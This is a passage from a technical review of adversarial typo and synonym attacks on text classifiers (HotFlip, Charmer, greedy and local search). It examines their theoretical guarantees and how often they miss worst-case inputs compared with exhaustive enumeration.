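f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y).

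In other words, permission to change one more word adds less to the loss when the attacker can already change many others. The typo example breaks this rule because "slo" adds 0.1 to the loss on the clean review but 2.5 once "dul" is in place.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let O be the best set of k words and Sₜ the greedy set after t steps. Adding all of O to Sₜ would close the gap between them. By diminishing returns, the k words of O gain at least as much when added separately to Sₜ as they do together, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy search takes the word with the largest gain, and therefore

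f(O) − f(Sₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − 1/k) × (f(O) − f(Sₜ)).

After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible rise in score. The bound is higher for small k, at 100% for one edit, 75% for two and 70% for three. On the typo review, greedy search achieved 0.7 of a possible 2.7, or 26%. It could fall below the bound only because the edits there had increasing returns.

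Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the gap in loss, not the error in measured accuracy. If the clean margin is −2.0 and the exact worst case is 0.5, a search that achieves 75% of the rise stops at about −0.1. The model still classifies that text correctly, so the input is counted as robust even though the worst-case attack would break it.

### The networks that qualify

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. One is a convolutional network in which each of several filters scores every short window of words, max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score, and the output is a weighted sum of those maxima. Returns diminish because an edit raises a filter's maximum only by the amount the new score exceeds it, and earlier edits can raise that maximum but not lower it. The theorem assumes that the windows do not overlap, that the output weights are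 non-negative, and that no replacement lowers any filter's response. It also leaves out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

The theorem also requires that each word have only one possible replacement. With two, it can fail. Suppose word 1's replacement raises filter 1 by 1, and word 2's raises filter 2 by 1. Word 3 has two possible replacements. One raises filters 1 and 2 by 1 each, and the other raises filter 3 by 0.5. An attacker who may change only word 3 gains 2, and being allowed to change word 2 as well adds nothing. But if the attacker may already change words 1 and 3, adding word 2 gains another 0.5, because words 1 and 2 can raise the first two filters while word 3 raises the third.

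Allowing several replacements per word causes a second problem, because computing f(X) exactly then means trying every combination of replacements for the words in X. Five words with ten versions each would take 100,000 model runs. Real greedy attacks avoid this by fixing each replacement as they go. The max-pooled score still has diminishing returns when counted over individual replacements instead of words, but the attacker may now choose at most one replacement from each word's list. *Online Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) gives greedy search's exact guarantee under such a rule as one half of the best achievable score.

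A two-word example comes close to that limit. Changing word 1 can raise filter 1 by 1 or filter 2 by 1.1, and changing word 2 can raise filter 2 by 1. Greedy search first uses word 1 to raise filter 2 by 1.1, after which changing word 2 adds nothing, so its total is 1.1. The best attack uses word 1 on filter 1 and word 2 on filter 2, for a total of 2.

Greedy search reaches at least half the optimal score because, at each word, the replacement it picked gained at least as much as the optimal one would have at that point. By diminishing returns, the optimal replacements would gain no more than this when added to the finished greedy solution, so adding all of them could at most double its score. The argument works for any order in which the search visits the words, so it also covers attacks that rank the words once and then go through all of them in turn.

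Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, recover the full 1 − 1/e with a more elaborate method that runs greedy search and then makes local improvements on a modified score. Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Maximization of Functions with Bounded Curvature under Partition Matroid Constraints*, cite a classical result that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat that ratio.

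The other network in Lei and colleagues' proof is a recurrent one that reads the text word by word and carries forward a single number. Its weights on that number must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, so that each further increase in the input adds less to the output. The best replacement for a word is then the same whatever changes elsewhere in the text, and the guarantee holds even when each word has several possible replacements. Requiring concavity is restrictive, though, because ReLU is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs.

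Neither theorem covers the classifiers they attacked in their experiments. The recurrent one had 512 hidden units instead of one, and the convolutional one used dropout even at test time. On the convolutional network, they compared ordinary greedy search with a joint search that picks five words by the size of their gradients and tries all combinations of replacements for them. With 20% of words open to change, the joint search fooled the fake-news classifier on 45.4% of articles and greedy search on 28.4%. They note that part of the difference may come from dropout, since random noise can hide the effect of a single replacement. But the difference would also be expected if useful edits often work only in combination.

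### Why the bound does not carry over to transformers

A transformer such as BERT recomputes each word's vector as a mixture of the others, with weights that depend on the whole text. One edit can therefore increase or decrease the effect of another. A replacement can also raise some internal features and lower others, and the output weights include both positive and negative values. The architecture has no equivalent of the max-pooling or concave activation that the proofs rely on.

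Measurements on BERT confirm that the property fails. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports a film review in which a synonym swap raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.92 millionths on the clean text and by 4.77 millionths after "cinema" had replaced another word. Probabilities this small are almost exponential in the model's logits, so edits with independent effects on the logits could produce this pattern. But the second gain is also larger on a logarithmic scale, at 0.165 compared with 0.113. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports a larger violation, in which the same edit gained 0.0024 when added to a smaller set of edits and 0.0281 when added to a larger one. Extra edits also lowered the score in that example, so the score was not monotone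 either.

Liu and colleagues then tested 100 texts each on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. Only one of the 300 texts had a submodular score. The test is strict because one small violation anywhere in the search space is enough to fail it. This result rules out using the 63% figure for these models, but it doesn't show that greedy search usually does badly on them.

### Local search, which can take edits back

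Liu and colleagues proposed a local search that can undo its own choices. It starts from the original text and at each step considers replacing another word, restoring a changed word, or exchanging one replacement for a different one, possibly at another word. It makes whichever change raises the score most and stops when none does. On the typo review with a limit of two edits, it would make the same edits as greedy search, "fim" and "dul", then exchange "fim" for "slo" and reach 0.7. It could still fail if it had chosen two decoys and exchanging either of them for one edit from the damaging pair lowered the loss.

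Their guarantee does not require submodularity. It uses an index of how far the score departs from it: take two edits, add up their separate gains, subtract their joint gain, and find the lowest result over all pairs and starting texts. For "dul" and "slo" on the clean review this is 0.2 + 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.4. When some word has more than two substitutes, the theorem implies

2 × f(found) ≥ f(best) + c × index,

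where c is a count that depends on how many substitutes there are and how the two solutions overlap. For a text of 20 words with five substitutes each, where the search and the optimum each use five substitutes and share none, c is 470. An index of −0.01 then lowers the right-hand side by 4.7. Since f is a probability, the guarantee is empty unless the departure from submodularity is minute.

They conclude that if the score is submodular, local search achieves at least a third of the optimum, or half if some word has more than two substitutes. The proof of the second figure gives any forbidden combination, such as two substitutes for the same word, a score of zero. The first forbidden addition then removes the whole score and the second removes nothing, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The guarantee of half does hold if the score has diminishing returns on all combinations and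 never falls as edits are added, and greedy search then has the same guarantee. No single change improves the 1.1 solution in the two-word example.

They also enumerated every combination of substitutes for one randomly chosen film-review sentence and a BERT classifier, to compare local search with the true optimum. The theorem's lower bound was close to 0.5, and local search came close to the optimum. One sentence is very little evidence about how often this happens. They then compared local search with the search methods of five earlier attacks, and it had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 settings. Against BERT on film reviews, local search succeeded on 92.9% of texts, and a greedy attack that ranks words by importance succeeded on 78.6%. Local search used about 614 model runs per text, and the greedy attack used 128. The greedy attack therefore missed at least 14% of the texts even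 though they were breakable, but the comparison does not measure how many local search missed.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, sought a guarantee for smooth deep classifiers. They treat each changeable feature as a slot machine with an unknown payout and bound the expected regret, which is the payout lost by not always choosing the best machine. Such bounds assume that payouts stay stable during the search, but each edit to a text can change the value of the next. The researchers report that payouts were roughly stable over short stretches in their experiments, but did not prove it.

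### What random draws guarantee

Sampling has a guarantee that requires nothing of the model. Suppose each draw has probability q of landing in the top fraction q of the perturbation set, ranked by loss. One draw misses that fraction with probability 1 − q, and K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. The chance that the best of K draws lies in the top fraction is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

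| Top fraction | Chance with K = 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, so a hundred draws are as likely to reach the top 1% of 200 million texts as the top 1% of 14,000. A 95% chance of reaching the top fraction q takes roughly 3/q draws, or about 300 for the top 1%.

But the guarantee is about an edit's rank, while training and evaluation depend on its loss. Suppose that 3 of the 14,271 possible edits to a 100-character text fool the model, with losses around 0.6, and that every other edit leaves the loss below −1.0. The top 1% contains about 142 edits, and 139 of them don't fool the model. A hundred draws have a 63% chance of reaching the top 1% but only a 2% chance of finding one of the three that do. Most of the time, the attack returns a text in the top few per cent whose loss is more than 1.6 below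 the worst case.

The same budget of a hundred draws is enough if damaging edits are common. Suppose any typo inside one particular five-letter word fools the model. The word's letters and the gaps between them take up 9 of the 201 slots, so a hundred draws have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one of them.

The hardest case for sampling is a pair of edits that do harm only together. In the typo review, one draw in three picks the right pair. But in a text with 14,271 ways to make each edit and only one damaging pair, a hundred draws have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

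LEAF's two rounds improve the odds of finding the worst text, provided its whitespace test works. With ρ = 50, the first round has about a 22% chance of drawing a given slot out of 201, and the second has about a 51% chance of drawing a given character out of 70. LEAF would therefore find a unique worst text about 11% of the time, even if the test always picked the right slot when it was drawn. A hundred plain draws would find it 0.7% of the time.

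### What a failed search leaves open

A search proves a weakness if it finds one, but otherwise rules out only the candidates it tried. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out what conditions would make a failed search evidence of robustness. They study attacks that generate a list of paraphrases, turn them into vectors with a second embedding model, and accept those within a distance η of the original's vector.

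If a search finds no successful attack on any of n independent inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ its success rate on new inputs is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). For 100 inputs and 95% confidence, this is about 3%. The bound applies only to that search procedure, and a better search could still succeed on every input.

The candidates must cover the permitted region densely for a search to support conclusions about all possible attacks. Using a linear approximation around the original text, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if every point of a slightly smaller region lies within a distance r of some candidate, the search achieves at least (η − 2r)/η of the greatest possible movement towards the decision boundary. When r is a tenth of η, this fraction is 80%, and a failed search certifies robustness within 80% of the original distance.

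This takes too many candidates to be practical, because the number grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a paraphrase can vary. With 32 directions, as in some of the experiments, making the cover ten times finer multiplies the number of candidates by about 10³². A search along the single most damaging direction would need far fewer, but it covers only one classifier's output layer at a time, and real paraphrases seldom lie along that direction.

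A test on FinBERT, a classifier of sentiment in financial news, shows how much a small search can miss. It used 185 sentences with up to 40 paraphrases of each. Trying 4 random paraphrases per sentence changed the prediction for about 11% of the sentences. Trying 25 raised the share to 31%, and trying all of them raised it to 39%. A tester who tried only four would have reported 89% of the sentences as robust, missing successful attacks on about 28% of the full set. Even the full lists don't contain every possible paraphrase, so 39% is a lower bound on the share of breakable sentences.

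## Experiments that compare attacks with full enumeration

The theorems do not establish how much an attack misses on the networks people train, so researchers have had to measure it. Three studies of text classifiers ran an attack and a full enumeration on the same models with the same permitted edits. Two tested HotFlip, which missed between 10% and 92% of the breakable inputs on ordinary models and models trained against it. The third tested Charmer, which missed about 0.4%. A fourth study, on program synthesis, compared greedy and exhaustive search at two edits.

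### HotFlip on keyboard typos and synonyms

Huang and colleagues used sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) and news items from AG News. Their classifiers were small, with one convolutional layer of 100 filters, an averaging step and one to three further layers. The AG News model and one SST model took characters as input, and a second SST model took whole words.

In the character models, the attacker could replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. Each letter had only one permitted replacement, so the attack only had to choose which letters to replace. For example, "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions with one, two or three typos. In the word model, the attacker could replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech.

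Huang and colleagues trained each classifier in four ways. Ordinary training used the original texts. Adversarial training gave equal weight to the original text and the one HotFlip found. Data augmentation did the same with a randomly altered text. Verifiable training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The researchers then ran HotFlip and enumeration on the test sets, with up to three edits on SST and two on AG News, because enumerating three on AG News would have taken too long.

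| Data and edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy | Share of breakable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 62% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 8% |
| | Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 64% |
| | Verifiable | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 100% |
| SST words, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 90% |
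| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79% |
| | Data augmentation | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 92% |
| | Verifiable | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 87% |
| AG characters, 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 58% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 56% |
| | Data augmentation | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 66% |
| | Verifiable | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 100% |

The largest error is on the SST character model with adversarial training. Of the 1,821 test sentences, enumeration found successful attacks on about 970 that the model had classified correctly, while HotFlip found them on about 75. Measured with HotFlip alone, the model's robust accuracy is 74.9%, almost three times the true figure.

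With synonym substitutions, HotFlip overstated robust accuracy by only 1.5 points on the ordinary model and 2.2 on the adversarially trained one. On AG News, it overstated robust accuracy by 10.3 and 3.9 points, respectively. HotFlip found almost the same share of breakable inputs on both AG News models, so the error was smaller on the adversarially trained model only because it had fewer of them.

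Huang and colleagues also printed four texts for which enumeration found a successful attack and HotFlip did not. One was the "sern" typo. In another, the model switched from positive to negative when "choose your reaction: a.) that sure is funny!" became "choose tour reaction". The word model switched from negative to positive when a film that "fails loudly in execution" became one that "fails aloud". Each attack needs only one replacement, although the rules allowed three, so these misses can't be explained by replacements that work only in combination. Testing the 26 one-typo versions of the "seen them" sentence would have found "sern".

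### Where the slope goes wrong in a one-layer network

The design of the SST character model narrows down the likely cause. Each filter computes a weighted sum over five neighbouring characters, so the sum's slope gives the exact change when a character is replaced. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. The only later steps are an average and another weighted sum, for which slopes are also exact. HotFlip's estimate for a single typo can therefore be wrong only if the typo moves a filter's sum across zero.

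Suppose typo A raises one filter's sum from 0.5 to 0.8, typo B raises another's from −0.1 to 0.9, and the outputs of both filters contribute equally to the score for the wrong label. After ReLU, typo A adds 0.3 to its filter's output and typo B adds 0.9. But the second filter's sum starts below zero, where ReLU has zero slope, so HotFlip estimates that B has no effect and picks A.

The same design limits how much typos can interact. Two typos at least five characters apart never fall within the same filter window, so their effects on the margin add up. An attack that measured the effect of each typo alone and applied the three most harmful would find the worst case unless that case included typos close together. The misses are therefore more likely to come from faulty estimates of these effects than from combining typos badly.

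It may also explain why adversarial training made HotFlip so much worse at finding failures. Training lowered the loss on the typos that HotFlip selected but did not directly target typos that do harm by switching filters on, so those would make up more of the remaining failures. This is a conjecture, because Huang and colleagues did not examine the filters.

Other researchers have tried to rely less on the estimate. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes HotFlip+, a slower variant that uses gradients to discard unpromising flips and then runs the model on many of the rest. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that HotFlip can also try the same candidates repeatedly without improving the result.

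### HotFlip on nine mixtures of edits

In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) repeated the comparison with a wider range of edits and let the attacker combine different kinds. They reused the SST networks of Huang and colleagues and trained a smaller version of the AG network. One altered news item begins "yk. company wins granf to st8dy peptides", with one swap of neighbouring letters and two keyboard typos. These edits changed the ordinary model's classification from Science and Technology to World.

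Limits on the attacker kept enumeration feasible. On AG News, the attacker could use each of two kinds of edit up to twice, but only within the first 30 or 35 characters. In the character-level SST experiments, it could use each kind once at most, anywhere in the sentence. In the word-level ones, it could use each kind up to twice, choosing from synonyms, duplicated words and deletions of five common words such as "the" and "of".

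The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip and exact robust accuracy, in that order.

| Model and permitted edits | Ordinary training | Share found | Training with HotFlip | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG characters: swaps, replacements | 87.5 / 71.5 / 60.1 | 58% | 86.6 / 85.7 / 84.9 | 53% |
| AG characters: deletions, replacements | 87.5 / 79.0 / 62.5 | 34% | 85.8 / 84.9 / 82.7 | 29% |
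| AG characters: insertions, replacements | 87.5 / 79.1 / 59.0 | 29% | 86.8 / 85.9 / 82.6 | 21% |
| SST words: deletions, synonyms | 82.4 / 68.9 / 64.4 | 75% | 80.8 / 74.4 / 68.3 | 51% |
| SST words: duplicates, synonyms | 82.4 / 55.8 / 47.9 | 77% | 80.8 / 68.7 / 56.0 | 49% |
| SST words: all three | 82.4 / 54.8 / 42.4 | 69% | 81.2 / 69.0 / 51.0 | 40% |
| SST characters: swaps, replacements | 77.0 / 36.5 / 23.0 | 75% | 71.4 / 63.9 / 34.8 | 20% |
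| SST characters: deletions, replacements | 77.0 / 50.7 / 25.8 | 51% | 76.6 / 67.1 / 38.0 | 25% |
| SST characters: insertions, replacements | 77.0 / 51.0 / 24.4 | 49% | 76.1 / 70.4 / 33.4 | 13% |

In all nine rows, HotFlip found a smaller share of the breakable inputs on the HotFlip-trained model. With swaps and replacements on AG News, it overstated that model's robust accuracy by only 0.8 points but missed almost half of the few inputs that remained breakable.

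Zhang and colleagues also trained models with their own method, which searches for some kinds of edit and uses a provable upper bound for the others. One version uses HotFlip for the search. With word deletions and synonyms, the model trained with it scored 73.5% under HotFlip and 70.2% under enumeration, so HotFlip found 67% of the breakable inputs. With all three kinds of word edit, the scores were 68.1% and 55.1%, and HotFlip found 45% of the breakable inputs.

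### Charmer at one edit

HotFlip's results are weak evidence about attacks that run the model on their candidates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one such attack, Charmer, in their paper on certified robustness. The attacker could insert, delete or replace one character, and new characters could be any in the dataset except capitals. They added two datasets of longer texts, IMDB (film reviews) and Fake-News (news articles). They trained three copies of each model from different random starting points and averaged the results.

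The networks had one convolutional layer and a constraint, called a Lipschitz bound, that prevents any one edit from changing the margin by more than 1. The three versions of the constraint measure distances between character vectors with different norms (∞, 1 and 2). Times are average seconds per text.

| Dataset | Norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer | Exact robust accuracy | Share found | Charmer time | Enumeration time |
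|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | ∞ | 65.23 | 47.90 | 47.87 | 99.8% | 5.70 | 16.15 |
| | 1 | 69.63 | 54.47 | 54.43 | 99.7% | 5.43 | 15.33 |
| | 2 | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 99.0% | 7.32 | 29.12 |
| SST-2 | ∞ | 63.95 | 39.68 | 39.68 | 100% | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| | 1 | 69.69 | 45.26 | 45.22 | 99.8% | 1.91 | 2.31 |
| | 2 | 69.95 | 48.81 | 48.78 | 99.9% | 2.09 | 4.23 |
| Fake-News | ∞ | 100.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 100% | 66.82 | 972.46 |
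| | 1 | 98.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 100% | 67.11 | 978.94 |
| | 2 | 98.00 | 88.67 | 88.67 | 100% | 73.52 | 1,224.45 |
| IMDB | ∞ | 74.57 | 67.43 | 67.43 | 100% | 14.16 | 130.49 |
| | 1 | 69.57 | 61.17 | 61.00 | 98.0% | 14.44 | 134.23 |
| | 2 | 60.60 | 46.87 | 46.73 | 99.0% | 16.24 | 261.99 |

The largest gap is 0.17 points, on IMDB, where Charmer missed 5 of 257 breakable texts over the three copies of the model. Judging from the percentages, it missed about 17 of roughly 4,100 breakable cases over all 36 models. Accuracy on IMDB varied widely between copies, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points in one row, but this doesn't make the gap less reliable, because Charmer and enumeration ran on the same copies.

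Charmer's speed advantage over enumeration depends on the length of the text. On SST-2 sentences, Charmer took half to four-fifths as long as enumeration, so there was little reason not to enumerate. On Fake-News articles, it took about a minute, compared with 16 to 20 minutes for enumeration. Because enumeration took so long, the experiment covered only 50 of these articles, compared with up to 1,000 texts from each of the other datasets. Charmer found every breakable case on Fake-News, but there were only 43.

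With two edits allowed, Charmer reduced the accuracy of the best AG-News model to 46.47%. Enumeration timed out on every dataset at that radius, so the study does not establish how close Charmer comes to the worst case when it has to combine edits.

The constraint also makes the models less accurate than those in normal use. On a validation set of SST-2 sentences, networks of this design scored 86% to 89% without the constraint and 63% to 67% with it. Always giving the same answer scored about 56%. An attack that works almost perfectly on such weak classifiers may do worse on accurate ones.

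The networks also suit Charmer's whitespace test. Each character, including the space, has its own vector, so the test avoids its blind spots with the tokenisers of BERT and CLIP. The networks add up the filter outputs regardless of position, so an edit affects only the windows around it. A test space changes roughly the same windows as any other character written in that slot, so it should be a fairly good guide to the slot's importance.

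These scores, like HotFlip's, count only misclassified inputs, so they do not give the loss gap.

### Greedy search at two edits in programming by example

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, measured how often a greedy search misses successful pairs of edits. They attacked systems that infer a program from a few inputs and outputs. Given "Ada Lovelace → Ada" and "Grace Hopper → Grace", such a system infers a program that returns the first word. If an attacker changes the second output to "Hopper", returning the second word fits the examples equally well, and the system may choose that program instead. Each edit replaces the whole output of one example, so the attack corrupts the examples used to infer a program rather than a piece of prose.

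Si and Zhang built sets of 30 tasks in which the intended program and an incorrect one give different outputs on one, two or three of the examples. They compared exhaustive search over a fixed list of replacement outputs with greedy search and with beam search with a width of 32.

When the programs disagreed on one example, all three searches succeeded on every task with one edit. When they disagreed on two or three, no single edit worked. With two edits, exhaustive search and beam search succeeded on all of these tasks, while greedy search failed on all of them.

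Greedy search failed because no first edit lowered accuracy on its own. Suppose the intended program and its rival disagree on three examples. If the attack changes one of these to match the rival, the intended program gets one example wrong and the rival gets two wrong. The system still returns the intended program, so its accuracy on new inputs does not fall. Every other first edit also leaves accuracy unchanged, so greedy search has no basis for choosing between them. Changing a second of the three examples to match the rival leaves the intended program with two errors and the rival with one, and the system switches to the rival.

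In the tasks with two or three disagreements, there were only 18 or 21 possible first edits, so a beam of 32 could keep them all. Its second round then covered every pair, as exhaustive search did. The beam's success therefore does not show that a beam of 32 would work on a text with 14,271 possible edits, where it would keep about one in 450 after the first round.

Text classifiers also give a greedy attack more information, because their loss usually changes a little with every typo, whereas accuracy in these tasks stays level until the system switches programs. In the "dull, slow film" example, the useful first typos raised the loss, but the decoy raised it more. Greedy search can fail in both settings, but a 100% failure rate on tasks where the first steps leave accuracy unchanged does not estimate how often it fails on text.

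Exhaustive search finds the worst case only among the candidates it is given. On a public benchmark, Si and Zhang found one task that a single edit could break. Searching 20 replacement outputs per example missed that attack, but searching 100 found it.

### Why HotFlip missed so much and Charmer so little

No study ran HotFlip and Charmer on the same model. The HotFlip experiments allowed two to six edits and included models trained against HotFlip, while the Charmer experiment allowed one edit and used models with a Lipschitz constraint. Comparing the headline figures therefore can't isolate the effect of the attack, but comparisons within each study can separate some of the causes.

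**Training against the same attack** has the clearest effect. In all twelve comparisons across the two HotFlip studies, HotFlip found a smaller share of the breakable inputs on a model trained with HotFlip than on an ordinary model. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points on AG News to 55 on SST characters. Training on random edits had no consistent effect, as the share rose in seven comparisons, stayed level in one and fell in four.

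The failures that remain after training with HotFlip seem to be especially hard for HotFlip to find. In the SST character experiments of Zhang and colleagues, HotFlip found 13% to 25% of the breakable inputs on models trained with HotFlip, compared with 36% to 61% on models trained by enumerating some kinds of edit and bounding the effect of the others. This difference is hard to explain only by successful training fixing the easy failures first and leaving ones that every attack would struggle to find, because the second set of models was more robust and so should have had fewer easy failures left.

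Training against HotFlip can't fully explain why it misses breakable inputs, though, because it also missed 10% to 71% of them on ordinary models, none of which had been trained against it.

The share of breakable inputs that HotFlip finds depends on the kind of edit, even on the same model. On the ordinary SST character model, it found 75% of them for swaps with replacements and 51% for deletions with replacements. Enumeration gave similar robust accuracies for the two sets (23.0% and 25.8%), and the sets are close in size because a sentence has almost as many pairs of neighbouring characters as characters. A swap amounts to two replacements, whereas a deletion shifts all the characters after it, which makes HotFlip's estimate of the edit's effect less reliable.

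**The effect of set size** is harder to isolate. Huang and colleagues point out that HotFlip's errors were larger with typos, where the set was much larger than with synonyms, but those results also come from different models and different kinds of edit. The ordinary word model of Zhang and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. Adding deletions to duplicates and synonyms lowered exact robust accuracy from 47.9% to 42.4%, but lowered accuracy under HotFlip only from 55.8% to 54.8%, so HotFlip found few of the new failures. The change also raised the maximum number of edits from four to six, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of set size from that of radius.

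An attack can find nearly all the breakable inputs even when the sets are large. Charmer found at least 99% of them on AG-News, in sets of up to 85,686 texts. HotFlip missed 10% of the breakable inputs on the ordinary synonym model, where no set held more than 5,136 texts.

The radius probably matters too. As Huang and colleagues allowed more synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off while enumeration kept finding more failures. Si and Zhang found that greedy search fails when an attack needs two edits that look harmless separately. Charmer was compared with enumeration only for single edits, where this problem can't arise, and that may explain some of its advantage over HotFlip. But examples from Huang and colleagues show that HotFlip can miss attacks that need only one edit, so a larger radius doesn't explain all its failures.

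**Estimating losses instead of measuring them** is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference. A wrong slope can make an attack miss a harmful single typo, as in the filter example, while Charmer tries every symbol in the slots it keeps. But the classifier studies don't isolate this cause, because none of them ran a measured-loss attack on a model trained with HotFlip. That experiment would take little compute on the SST character models of Huang and colleagues. With two typos, their largest set held 21,116 texts, so one could run HotFlip, a greedy search with measured losses and enumeration on the same sentences. If the greedy search matched enumeration, the slopes would explain the difference, and if it also failed, the problem would be in how greedy search combines edits.

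**The type of model** explains little of the disagreement, since all three classifier studies used shallow convolutional networks. The Lipschitz constraint may still have helped Charmer, but none of these studies tested Charmer without it. None of the results cover transformers, which is a more serious gap.

Exact robust accuracy can be computed for a transformer if the system around it limits the inputs it can receive. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) placed an encoder in front of BERT that gives many words and their typos the same code. The attacker could put one typo in every word, but the enormous number of possible texts reduced to a small number of encoded inputs. Running BERT on each of those gave an average exact robust accuracy of 71.3% over six tasks. This result applies to BERT with the encoder. Without it, small differences in spelling still reach the model,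 and how closely greedy attacks approximate the worst case on ordinary BERT remains an open question.

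## How the approximation improves as more candidates are tried

Charmer keeps n slots after its whitespace test and, when limited to one edit, tries every symbol in each of them. Raising n therefore brings the attack closer to exhaustive search, and when n includes every slot, the attack tries the whole perturbation set. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this to measure how the attack improves as it tries more candidates. They tested an ordinary BERT classifier, so the experiment also extends the evidence somewhat beyond the comparisons on small convolutional networks.

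### Charmer's sweep from 1 to 70 slots

They attacked SST-2 sentences with one edit and set n to 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The sentences had 213.72 slots on average and 489 at most. For comparison, they ran a version that chose its n slots at random and another that searched every slot. Searching every slot gives the highest success rate any one-edit attack can reach.

The success rate is the share of correctly classified sentences that an attack breaks. Dividing this rate by the success rate of the all-slots version gives the share of breakable sentences that the attack finds, because clean accuracy cancels out.

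Success kept rising with n, but more slowly beyond n = 20. Abad Rocamora and colleagues decided that the extra gain no longer justified the extra time, so they used n = 20 for their remaining experiments. The whitespace test did much better than random choice at every n and added only about 0.25 seconds per attack on average.

Success could not have fallen as n rose, since the slots Charmer keeps at n = 30 include those it keeps at n = 20. The comparison with random choice is more informative, although it slightly favours Charmer, which uses more model runs at the same n. Its whitespace test needs one run per slot, or about 214 for an average sentence. If each slot has 61 options, random choice could use those runs to try three or four more slots, which is a large addition at n = 1 but a small one at n = 20.

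Random choice does badly when only a few slots allow a successful attack. If there is one such slot among 214, a random choice of 20 includes it 9% of the time, and a choice of 70 includes it 33% of the time. With ten such slots, the chances of including at least one are 63% and 98%. The whitespace test ranks these slots higher, so Charmer reaches them with a smaller n.

The flattening after n = 20 doesn't by itself show that Charmer is close to the ceiling. In another experiment in the same paper, Charmer broke 64.02% of the sentences that this BERT model had classified correctly, using one edit and apparently n = 20. That would be 97% of the breakable sentences if the ceiling were 66%, but only 80% of them if the ceiling were 80%. The curve could look nearly flat in either case, because a gain of one percentage point for every ten extra slots is hard to see on a graph, yet it would add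 up to 19 points between n = 20 and n = 214. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did plot the ceiling next to the curve, which is the right check, but they don't give a figure for the remaining gap in their discussion.

The all-slots version gives a true upper bound only when the attack is limited to one edit, because with more edits it is a greedy search. Allowing more edits can also hide the effect of trying few candidates. The next table compares n = 1 with n = 20 on BERT when Charmer may make up to 10 edits, or 20 on AG-News. MNLI-m, QNLI and RTE test the relation between two texts, and the attack edits only one of them. The average number of edits covers successful attacks only.

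| Dataset | Success (%), n = 1 | Success (%), n = 20 | Edits, n = 1 | Edits, n = 20 | Seconds, n = 1 | Seconds, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 95.86 | 98.51 | 4.85 | 3.68 | 3.12 | 8.74 |
| MNLI-m | 100 | 100 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| QNLI | 94.69 | 97.68 | 2.21 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 9.19 |
| RTE | 89.55 | 97.01 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 2.50 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 1.74 | 1.47 | 0.34 | 1.27 |

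On SST-2, both versions broke every sentence, and the only sign of the fast version's smaller budget was that it needed 0.27 more edits on average. An attack that is allowed several edits can make up for a poor choice of slot with another edit. At a radius of one, it can make only one edit, so a poor choice can leave a breakable sentence counted as robust.

RTE seems to show the opposite trend, with fewer edits at n = 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the fast version failed on the hard examples, which need more edits, so its average edit count excludes them.

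### What each budget buys

Suppose a sentence has 214 slots, and each slot has 61 options, which are 60 characters and the empty symbol.

| Attack at one edit | Model runs | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 13,054 | 100% |
| Charmer, n = 70 | 4,484 | 34% |
| Charmer, n = 20 | 1,434 | 11% |
| Charmer, n = 1 | 275 | 2.1% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 100 | 0.8% |

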